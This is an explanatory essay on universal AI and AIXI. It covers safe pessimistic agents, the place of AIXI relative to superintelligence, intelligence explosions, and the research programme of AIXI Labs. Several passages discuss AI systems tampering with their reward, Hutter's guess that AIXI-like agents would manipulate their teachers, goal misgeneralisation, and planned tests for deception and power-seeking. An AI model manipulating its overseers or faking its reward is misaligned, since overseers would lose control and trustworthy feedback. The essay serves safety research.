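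However, the agent needs a lot of the mentors' time. In the theorem, it starts a random session with a mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$ in round $t$, and the sessions slowly get longer. With a discount of 0.9 per round, a session around round one million lasts about 23 rounds, so the mentors still control the agent nearly a fifth of the time. Their share falls below 1% only after many billions of rounds.

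The protection also doesn't cover disasters that take a long program to describe, it ends for any event that a mentor has already caused, and it depends on the mentors themselves acting safely. The Golden Handcuffs agent relies on an uncomputable prior, and Cohen and Hutter write that they gave up tractability to get their own guarantee.

A practical version would have to approximate this pessimism. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen points to RAMBO, a method by Marc Rigter and colleagues that trains two neural networks against each other. One chooses actions to raise the expected reward, and the other adjusts a model of the world to lower it while still fitting the past data. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be both superhuman and safe, but RAMBO's developers tested it only on fixed records of past actions, so it couldn't try anything new while it learned.

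## Is universal AI a stage before superintelligence or its limit?

Cohen hopes that developers could scale up a practical relative of a universal agent until it was superhuman, which would put universal AI before superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues instead treat universal AI as the limit. In their account, AI first reaches the level of a median human (AGI) and then overtakes large organisations of experts (ASI). Ever more powerful ASIs can then approach universal AI but never reach it.

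Older descriptions are vaguer about whether universal AI is a stage before superintelligence or its limit. Legg calls AIXI a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent in his thesis, and an announcement of a talk by Hutter (University of Adelaide, *Latest events*, 2025) describes universal AI as "a mathematical theory of machine super-intelligence". Neither phrase settles the question, because a model of something need not be its upper limit.

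### The endpoint view

To count as an ASI, a system must outperform tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to work on a problem, and it should need at most about a tenth of that time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with unlimited future technology, they could build an ASI to solve the problem, and no system could ever beat them.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI only if a large group of people could add nothing to its performance. They rejected this partly because it might make the standard much harder to meet, since people can use AI to improve their own abilities too. A system that matched human experts in every field but did no better would fall between AGI and ASI.

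This ordering is based on the Legg-Hutter score, but AGI and ASI have no exact place on that scale. Genewein and colleagues define both in terms of human tasks and assume that an ASI would score much higher than an AGI.

Taken literally, the score would barely depend on how well an agent does at any one task in our world. Suppose the shortest program for our world, together with one task in it, takes 1,000 bits. Complete success at that task then adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to an agent's score, so an agent could fail at it completely and still score almost as high as AIXI. The theorem that AIXI scores highest is about an average over all computable worlds, and it doesn't imply that AIXI would outperform an ASI in ours.

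### The argument for an intermediate stage

The opposite view is that universal AI comes first. It can be set out in four steps.

1. Universality is breadth of learning. A universal agent can learn in any computable environment.
2. Breadth doesn't determine how well an agent performs after a finite amount of data and computation.
3. A universal agent can therefore exist before a superintelligent one.
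4. More data and computation then raise its level until it is superintelligent.

This argument is a reconstruction. Genewein and colleagues, Hutter, and Legg do not rank exact AIXI below ASI. The argument also shows only that a universal agent *could* come first. Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. None of these routes requires a universal agent to come first.

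### Exact AIXI at its first step

A new AIXI has no experience of English, so if someone connected it to a keyboard and screen and asked it in English to design a vaccine, its first keystroke would depend only on its prior. It would fail the ASI test on nearly every task. More data would help, but more computing power wouldn't, because AIXI already has an unlimited amount.

The forum post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a superintelligent system with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible. It objects to treating intelligence as the ability to learn, separate from knowledge. Whether the two can be separated is the main disagreement about a newborn AIXI. The ASI threshold measures what a system can do now, while the Legg-Hutter score covers its whole life, including the time it spends learning.

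A trained ASI should also be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data, rather than an untrained one. Suppose a test follows a rule that takes 100 bits to describe. A specialist that has already learned the rule makes no mistakes, while Solomonoff induction may make up to 100. It could miss every question on a 50-question test, but it would miss at most 0.01% of a million questions. If it is first trained on the specialist's data, the mistakes it makes during that training don't count toward its test score.

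So the argument's third step is true of AIXI early on, when it has learned little. But it doesn't describe a stage in the development of AI, because nobody could build AIXI even in that early state.

### A weak approximation

The argument works better for AIXI approximations. MC-AIXI-CTW learned a simple version of Pac-Man on an ordinary workstation and was far from superintelligent. A short program could also search through all programs in parallel and get closer to AIXI the longer it ran. Agents like these can exist before an ASI.

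Whether they are universal is less clear. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that for any level of complexity, there is a computable predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence up to that level. But the predictor has to be about as complex as the most complex of those sequences. A simple predictor can learn to predict some sequences far more complex than itself, but not all of them.

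No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited data and computing time. If a predictor's program has 10,000 bits, there is a sequence with an only slightly longer description that it will fail to predict. Giving it more time hardly helps, since an instruction to run for $10^{30}$ steps adds very few bits to the program. AIXI can have a short definition and still cover every computable environment because it isn't computable itself, while a computable agent can only be universal to a degree.

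The fourth step is harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come from making the search more efficient, with better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates. These help at first but may exclude good solutions, which no amount of extra computing power can then recover. The approximations that improve fastest therefore tend to be less universal.

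Large neural networks may be a good compromise. If they keep enough breadth, today's models could already be the intermediate stage that the argument describes. Genewein and colleagues think the theory gives some support to the idea that current methods could reach ASI without hitting a fundamental barrier, but they say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

### Exact AIXI after long experience

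Now suppose that AIXI has been learning for a long time. Let $\mu$ be its true environment and $w$ the weight it now gives to $\mu$. Measure future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI's policy has the highest weighted average, so if an ASI took over from the same position, with the same possible actions,

$$w\,(V_\mu^{\text{ASI}}-V_\mu^{\text{AIXI}})\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\ne\mu}w_\nu\,(V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}}-V_\nu^{\text{ASI}})\;\le\;1-w.$$

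Dividing by $w$ shows that the ASI can beat AIXI in the true environment by at most $(1-w)/w$. If AIXI is 99% sure of its environment, this bound is about 0.01. It holds for any ASI, whatever it knows and however it works. No agent could do much better in the place of a well-informed AIXI, so such an AIXI can't be a stage below superintelligence.

But AIXI may never become well informed. In the lever game with a trap, an agent that avoids lever R can keep giving the true world, B, a weight of one sixth forever. The bound is then 5, which is no constraint on a scale from 0 to 1. An ASI that knew it was in world B would earn twice as much as AIXI.

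Giving both agents the same data removes part of this gap. If the ASI had learned about lever R from someone's notes, AIXI could read them too. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior, the notes might not help, because evidence that other agents pulled R safely doesn't refute the hypothesis that AIXI will be punished for pulling it.

An AIXI stuck like this might never reach the ASI threshold. It still wouldn't be an intermediate stage, because more computing power can't improve it and its own choices keep it from getting the data it needs.

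### Can intelligence explode if it has a maximum?

A ceiling on intelligence seems to rule out an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better and better successors. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses games to explore this. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, a player could easily learn a perfect strategy, and after that a faster computer would only make it play faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end. No one can carry it out, but players can keep getting closer to it. Hutter thinks AIXI may be a similar limit for intelligence in the real world.

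The choice of scale can affect whether progress towards a limit looks like an explosion. Suppose a chess program's intelligence $I$ rises steadily and reaches its maximum of 1 after one year. There is no explosion on this scale, but if we measure intelligence as $1/(1-I)$ instead, the values 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the curve goes to infinity within the year. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible.

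The philosopher Toby Ord gives a practical example of the same effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The average time a system works before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability, but 100% reliability is an ordinary kind of success on a limited set of tasks.

A small lead could also matter a lot near the maximum score. Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or controls resources, as a fraction of a second can decide a race, though he admits that the analogy is weak. He doubts that people are close to the maximum but can't rule it out. Genewein and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems, because people can copy software and run it faster.

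Hutter also separates speed from intelligence. If a simulated society and everything around it ran twice as fast, its members would notice no change, and an outsider would see them make the same decisions sooner. Because the ASI threshold takes thinking time into account and the Legg-Hutter score doesn't depend on it, a system could come much closer to ASI just by running faster, without its score getting any closer to AIXI's.

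In the long run, Hutter expects competition for computing resources to produce agents that resemble AIXI as closely as their resources allow. The end result might be a society of AIXIs. This again makes AIXI the endpoint. However, ordinary AIXI can't represent another AIXI, so the society would need something like the version with reflective oracles.

Hutter guesses that its members would manipulate their teachers to get more reward but wouldn't tamper with their own reward systems, because that would lead to death and little reward in the long run. The delusion-box argument casts doubt on the second guess, because an agent that could fake its reward and also keep itself safe would lose nothing by tampering.

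### Limits below the ceiling

Physical limits may keep real machines far below AIXI. Hans Bremermann estimated that physics allows at most about $10^{50}$ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit for the age of the universe, could perform roughly $2^{307}$ operations. Even if testing a program took only one operation, a search that tried every program could cover only those up to about 300 bits long, or fewer than 40 characters of text. Any ASI will need a much better search method.

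Ord lists several lower ceilings. Progress might stop at the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or the most that anyone could learn from the available data. It could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the system that started the process. The solar system has the energy of only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and a model that assumes perfect rationality might not describe any of them.

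Ord also expects each round of improvement to take some minimum time. If so, growth would accelerate as AI replaced human researchers, continue exponentially at a fast but steady rate, and then level off.

Some limits would apply even to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. It would have to wait for experiments to finish, its instruments would have finite precision, and it could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent. Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

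We can infer little from these limits about what an ASI could do in practice. No ASI will be able to play provably perfect chess, but ordinary computers already play far better than people. For many other problems, we can only learn how good an approximate solution that takes little compute can be by finding one and running it.

### Groups of AI systems

An ASI might be a group of AI systems, each no more capable than an AGI. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the number of running AI systems could grow 25-fold each year. At that rate, a thousand systems would become about 16 million in three years. If such a group could divide up problems well, it might outperform any human organisation even though none of its members was a universal agent.

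Hutter is more cautious. Beehives seem more intelligent than single bees, but he sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality. Genewein and colleagues also leave open which kinds of problem large groups would solve well.

AIXI's limit on expected reward also applies to groups of agents, if AIXI has the same sensors and robots as the group. A group that pools its observations and coordinates its actions follows a single policy, and no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior than AIXI does. The limit isn't guaranteed to hold when an AIXI with one keyboard and one screen is compared with a million robots, because the robots can see and do things that it can't.

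### Other ideals of intelligence

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel comes closest to denying that AIXI is the limit. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he suggests that minds far above the human level might not experience time as a linear flow, in which case prediction might matter less to them. He also suggests that a fixation on reward might be typical only of early minds that live with scarcity. He quotes Matt Mahoney's remark that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, but that none of them, except perhaps evolution, seems to be a reward-seeking learner.

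Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and he doesn't place AIXI below ASI in them. Any system that receives observations and takes actions still has a Legg-Hutter score, and AIXI's is the highest. He questions whether that score measures what would matter about such a mind.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an ideal for reasoners that can't work out every consequence of what they know. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, it might give a 10% chance that a very distant digit of π is 7, until it has had time to calculate the digit. Its probabilities count as rational if no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount against them while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is computable, though extremely slow. It handles a kind of uncertainty that every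 real ASI would face and AIXI never does, but it doesn't specify how to act, so it doesn't define an alternative upper limit for agents.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Its initial code includes axioms about its hardware, software and goal, and a method for searching for proofs. It makes a rewrite once it proves that doing so now is more useful than continuing to search for a better one. AIXI-tl can never avoid its $2^l$ slowdown because its search procedure is fixed, whereas a Gödel machine could replace a slow procedure if it could prove that doing so was worthwhile.

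A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, which is a demanding condition. Schmidhuber argues in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. But engineers usually adopt an improvement because it does well in tests, without proof. Genewein and colleagues add that a Gödel machine needs complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove.

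If a Gödel machine's goal is to maximize the same expected reward as AIXI, it can't score higher than AIXI. Its starting program could be one of Hutter's general methods. It would then be a clear example of the intermediate-stage argument, because it would start as a broad but slow learner and might later become superintelligent. How far it improved would depend on which changes it could prove to be improvements.

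## Why study AIXI before superintelligence exists: the case and the objections

Nobody can build AIXI, and the first superintelligence may look nothing like it. Cole Wyeth makes the fullest case for studying it anyway in his essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*. He proposes universal AI as a central paradigm for agent foundations, the search within AI safety research for a basic theory of what agents are and how they reason.

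### Wyeth's argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. A Bayesian superintelligence needs a rich prior, one that rules out very little in advance.
2. It must also optimize some utility function.
3. An agent with a rich prior and a utility function resembles AIXI in structure.
4. Analysing agents similar to AIXI is therefore the most direct route to understanding real superintelligent systems.

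If a superintelligence is Bayesian and has a stable goal, it needs a rich prior and a utility function almost by definition. Whether real systems will meet those conditions is an empirical question. The evidence that they are Bayesian is mixed. Small trained networks can match the exact Bayesian prediction almost perfectly, but leading language models change their predictions in ways that no Bayesian would. The Bayesian premise would gain support if these violations shrank as models became more capable, and it would be doubtful if a superhuman system still had them. To test for a stable goal, researchers could check whether a single utility function predicts a system's choices across many unrelated tasks. A system would fail this test if its preferences reversed when someone reworded the same choice.

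A system structured like AIXI won't necessarily behave like it. Even two AIXIs can behave differently if they use different reference machines, because the reference machine determines the prior, and a dogmatic prior can make an agent do nothing forever. So we can apply a theorem about AIXI to real systems only if it holds for a wide range of priors and under realistic changes to the model. Some conclusions don't hold under such changes. For example, AIXI defects against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, but an embedded agent may cooperate. The delusion-box argument looks more robust, since it requires only an agent that plans to maximize its reward and has found a way to fake that reward.

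To defend the claim that AIXI offers the *most direct* route, Wyeth compares theories by how much they assume people can see and change inside an AI system. Some theories describe only a system's incentives, from the outside. Others are about controlling the fine details of how a network learns, which Wyeth worries is too detailed an approach because nobody knows which details to aim for. Universal AI assumes a planner with an explicit goal and a predictor whose probabilities people can read but whose reasoning they can't. This is a fair description of a language model after its initial training on text. Wyeth concedes that it fits less well after reinforcement learning, which produces a policy with no separate planning step to inspect. The claim that AIXI is the most direct route would be weakened most if a rival theory correctly predicted some surprising behaviour of advanced agents and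 the work on AIXI did not.

### Riemann, Lebesgue and the use of a flawed model

Wyeth doesn't think AIXI is a perfect model. He compares it to the Riemann integral, the definition of the area under a curve that students usually learn first. This definition divides the horizontal axis into short intervals, puts a rectangle on each, and adds up the rectangles' areas. It fails for a function that equals 1 at every fraction between 0 and 1 and 0 at every other number in that range. Every interval, however short, contains both kinds of number, so the areas can add up to 0 or 1 depending on where one measures the rectangles' heights.

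Henri Lebesgue's later definition groups points by the value of the function instead. The fractions take up no length in total, so the area is 0. The two definitions agree whenever the Riemann integral of such a bounded function exists. Wyeth argues that throwing out the older integral without first understanding exactly where it failed would have made no sense, and that the same holds for AIXI.

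The comparison assumes that AIXI's successor will agree with it wherever AIXI works. Reflective AIXI is a promising case because it keeps the same kind of planning and adds environments that contain other agents as powerful as itself. If the successor started from quite different principles, AIXI would look more like a dead end than a precursor.

Wyeth wants researchers to try to prove each alleged flaw in AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter did when they tried to formalize its failures as an embedded agent and show that they occur. Critics of AIXI also find it useful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses it mainly as a foil, an agent that stands outside its world, but also as an inspiration. The paper describes AIXI as well understood and seeks the same kind of understanding of an agent inside its world.

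### Chess with unlimited computing power

An older argument for studying impossible agents comes from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but he based this on the mistaken belief that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position.

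In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to its end. The search is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no computer could finish it. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 47 years later, and that took new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once a single reply shows it to be worse than an alternative. The Alignment Forum entry *unbounded analysis* concludes that a practical solution may come decades after a solution for an unlimited computer, but that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem is.

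Nate Soares applied this test to AI in a 2015 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. If we had a computer the size of Jupiter, we know from AIXI roughly how to program it to maximize a number that arrives from a box nobody can break open, but we don't know how to program it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. AIXI's hypotheses are opaque programs that output observations and rewards, so the agent can't look inside one and count the carbon atoms. It would also have to keep recognising diamond after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. More hardware wouldn't help with either difficulty, which suggests that a piece of theory is missing.

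Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare the study of AIXI to Richard Feynman's 1959 talk about tiny machines. Feynman argued from known physics that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin, long before anyone had the tools to write that small. No physical device could run exact AIXI, so they apply this kind of analysis to finite, computable variants. They think AIXI matters, even if nobody builds AI by approximating it, because it was the first model of general intelligence complete enough to support formal arguments about how such agents would behave.

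Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring showed that in some worlds that can alter an agent's memory, the simplest random agent can outperform the most intelligent deterministic one. For example, if the world wipes an agent's memory after every round, a deterministic agent that sees the same thing each time will repeat the same action forever, even if it is wrong, while an agent that tosses a coin will sometimes choose the right one.

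The method has known pitfalls. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a computer would expose may go unnoticed. A theorist can also assume the difficulty away. For example, a theorist studying how an agent might safely design its own successor could let the agent simulate the successor exactly, but then the successor has to be smaller than the agent, which rules out the interesting case. Or the theorist can hide the difficulty in a symbol, for instance by adding a term to AIXI's equation that represents the value of its actions' effects on its own hardware, without saying how to calculate that value. According to *unbounded analysis*, one warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write.

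### AIXI Labs

Few people work on universal AI, and its organisations are new. In August 2025 Wyeth announced a website for the field, the UAI community hub, in *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*. Hutter had more applicants than he could supervise and wanted the site to connect students with other senior researchers. He also hoped to hold more regular meetings and perhaps fund some independent researchers.

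AIXI Labs, a non-profit based in London, followed in July 2026. Its job notice lists a core team of three: Wyeth as executive director, Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. The non-profit also offers quarterly fellowships, with stipends of roughly £5,000 to £10,000 according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

AIXI Labs' strategy depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is very hard, the lab hopes to make the danger clear to leading scientists early, using theory and experiments whose results would seem surprising without that theory. This would strengthen the case for pausing AI development. If alignment is easier and there is a little more time, the lab hopes to turn cautious agents like Michael Cohen's into working safeguards for agents built on language models. It plans to test both the predicted risks, such as deception and the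 pursuit of power, and the proposed remedies. Research meant to establish a danger may tend to find one, but AIXI Labs has promised to publish contrary results.

AIXI Labs' view of the problem centres on traps, which are situations an agent can't recover from. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), Wyeth argues that every approach to alignment meets the same obstacle. AIXI Labs says the central question is how to teach an agent to act competently on people's behalf without corrupting the teaching. This question can't be formulated in textbook reinforcement learning, which assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI Labs says that if efficient algorithms with guarantees existed for worlds with traps, it would study those instead.

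Wyeth's "modest stance" is that nothing simpler than AIXI will do. A simpler model that showed all the same problems would refute it. The lever game with a trap shows one of them, a sensible agent that stops exploring too soon, but someone had to list its three possible worlds in advance. In Cohen's tampering argument, the agent comes up with the hypothesis that reward is whatever number the camera sees, which a designer might never have listed. A model with a short list of worlds would include that hypothesis only if its author added it. This is a good reason to want a very broad set of hypotheses, though it doesn't show that the set has to be as broad as AIXI's.

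AIXI Labs also claims, more boldly, that agents which keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It says this claim needs more rigour. The open questions include how agents should reason about themselves as they improve, how limits on computation change the preference for simple explanations, and whether some other predictor that a computer can approximate in the limit is better than Solomonoff induction.

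### Would trained systems converge?

A reader of the announcement pointed out that the claim could mean either that a theorist can define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, or that the systems companies train will converge to it. The reader found the first plausible but saw little reason to believe the second, partly because developers use reward only as a signal of what they want.

A large enough table of AIXI's first actions scores almost as well as AIXI, so in one sense theorists have settled the first version. But no training method would find that table, so we can't infer anything about trained systems from its existence.

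Ebtekar and colleagues collect some evidence about training. Suppose someone picks a wide network's weights at random until the network fits the data. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that the resulting network is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute, because such functions occupy more of the space of possible weights. The procedure therefore favors simple functions, though nobody designed it to. Nobody knows yet whether it also favors short programs, or what the result implies for practical training, which doesn't pick weights at random.

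Ebtekar and colleagues also note that training on the output of random programs can't by itself explain why a network does well on unseen inputs, because infinitely many rules fit any finite training set. Some of the network's preference among those rules must come from its design and the way it learns. They therefore propose measuring how closely the preferences of successful methods match a universal preference before the methods see any data. A strong match would support the convergence claim for prediction, and a strong preference for something unrelated to program length or accessible information would count against it.

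Wyeth expects developers to run systems on longer tasks and to keep updating them from rewards along the way, which would make the systems' situation more like AIXI's. Researchers could test whether their behaviour also becomes more like AIXI's by placing successive generations of trained agents in small worlds where the Bayes-optimal policy is known. The claim that it does would gain support if the agents' choices kept getting closer to that policy, and lose support if the gap stopped shrinking while the agents continued to improve at other tasks.

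The programme doesn't depend entirely on convergence. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using universal induction as a baseline and explaining the ways real systems depart from it. This position is safer but less ambitious, because a baseline doesn't predict what a more advanced system will do.

### A goal that is already installed

AIXI's equation contains its goal, whereas a trained network may pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Safety researchers call the problem of preventing this *inner alignment*, and critics object that a theory that assumes the goal can't help solve it.

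Wyeth replies that the distinction is less sharp than it looks, because AIXI has to learn where its reward comes from. Suppose a game rewards an agent for collecting a coin, and the coin is always beside the exit during training. If someone then moved the coin, an AIXI whose prior strongly favoured the exit as the source of reward would run past the coin to the exit, just as a network with the wrong goal would.

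After finding that the exit gave no reward, however, AIXI would try something else, unless its prior also predicted that experimenting would be disastrous. A network whose learned goal was the exit itself would have no reason to change. AIXI can therefore imitate this failure only if its prior is bad enough for its mistaken belief to survive the evidence. The theory doesn't explain how training would produce a goal that is independent of reward.

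Wyeth also doubts that a very capable system would keep such a goal. Training rewards it on a huge range of tasks, and people worry about neural networks because they generalise well. If a change of date were enough to make a system abandon reward for some other aim, he asks why the change wouldn't ruin its abilities too. One answer is that false beliefs cause failures whatever an agent wants, so experience keeps correcting them, but an agent that successfully pursues the wrong goal doesn't experience this as failure. Wyeth's argument would gain support if more capable systems were more likely to choose reward when it conflicted with a proxy that had always accompanied it in training.

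He concedes that theorems about AIXI apply to real systems only in the limit, at best, and he expects that only guarantees that can tolerate constant factors will carry over. Errors of that size could spoil an attempt to give a machine human values, so studying AIXI has made him think less about installing the right values and more about control. He has the most confidence in a plan to build an agent that does little damage while it keeps asking people to clarify its goals.

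### Is the effort wasted?

Chess is a favorable example for the approach of first solving a problem with unlimited computing power, because practical chess programs still search a tree of moves. Sorting a list is a less favorable example. With an unlimited computer, one could try every possible order until one was correct. Twenty names have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, so a computer that checked a billion per second could need 77 years. A practical method, merge sort, divides the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, using fewer than 70 comparisons. Merge sort uses no ideas from the exhaustive method, which requires knowing only what a sorted list is.

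If intelligence is like sorting, AIXI defines the task but provides little information about how real systems will do it. The definition is still useful because intelligence, unlike sorting, has no agreed definition.

A reader of the MIRI post made a related complaint, that assuming unlimited computing power can make researchers ask the wrong questions. Soares worried about what happens to the concept of diamond when an agent replaces its model of the world with a deeper one. The reader argued that an agent with limited computing power would keep both models, using one of everyday objects most of the time and one of atoms when the added precision was worth the extra computation. Researchers should therefore ask how the agent connects the two. This seems right, and it shows how an assumption made for convenience can influence what researchers study.

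Soares answered another critic in the same discussion with a historical example. Early AI programmers wrote large collections of rules by hand, and they could have said that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge in graphs that obey the laws of probability, and these graphs replaced a whole class of improvised methods. The critic replied that the graphs had displaced handwritten rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing them nearly everywhere.

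Later events support the critic about which methods would succeed. They give less support to another prediction sceptics made at the time, that general AI would be a patchwork of special-purpose techniques with no resemblance to a theory like AIXI. Developers now train large general networks to predict text and then improve them with rewards, which is closer to AIXI's combination of prediction and reward than to a patchwork. But nobody developed these systems by scaling AIXI down. So far the theory has been more useful for describing powerful AI than for building it, which is roughly what Muehlhauser and Hibbard hoped for.

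The experiments that AIXI Labs plans will be a fairer test of whether studying AIXI is useful than these analogies are. The objection that the work is a waste would be much weaker if a safeguard derived from the theory, such as pessimism about untried actions, protected language-model agents better than safeguards engineers found by trial and error. The objection would be hard to answer if the theory only ever explained dangers that testing had already revealed.

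### Could the work make AI more dangerous?

Another reader asked what AIXI Labs would do if it discovered something that made AI more capable. A safety organisation would particularly want to avoid helping to build an agent that cares only about its reward.

The organisation's replies were partly reassuring. It studies variants of AIXI to develop safety measures for existing kinds of AI system, and it doesn't intend to promote training that makes language models more like AIXI. If anything, it expects to argue against such training. It added that engineers usually achieve new capabilities before theorists can explain them, and that all useful alignment research carries this risk.

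It also admitted that the concern has some basis. Some people would say that researchers who had thought hard about AIXI went on to play key roles at the leading AI companies, and a startup called Q Labs openly wants to create AIXI. According to MIRI, DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start work on AGI. If so, the theory encouraged at least one very ambitious project, whether or not it supplied any of the methods. Wyeth's own list of open problems includes finding a text that would prompt a universal predictor to write the code for a competent agent, with the advice that anyone who succeeds should perhaps keep the details private.

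AIXI Labs plans to publish its research openly, largely because it thinks superintelligence may arrive too soon for its papers to speed up progress much. For a similar reason, Wyeth decided in mid-2025 to release safety work as quickly as possible, though he put the chance of AGI within a few years below 50% at the time. Short timelines reduce the harm a published theorem could cause, but they leave equally little time for it to improve safety. The argument for openness is therefore strongest if safety researchers can use the theory sooner than developers can, and nobody has shown that they will.
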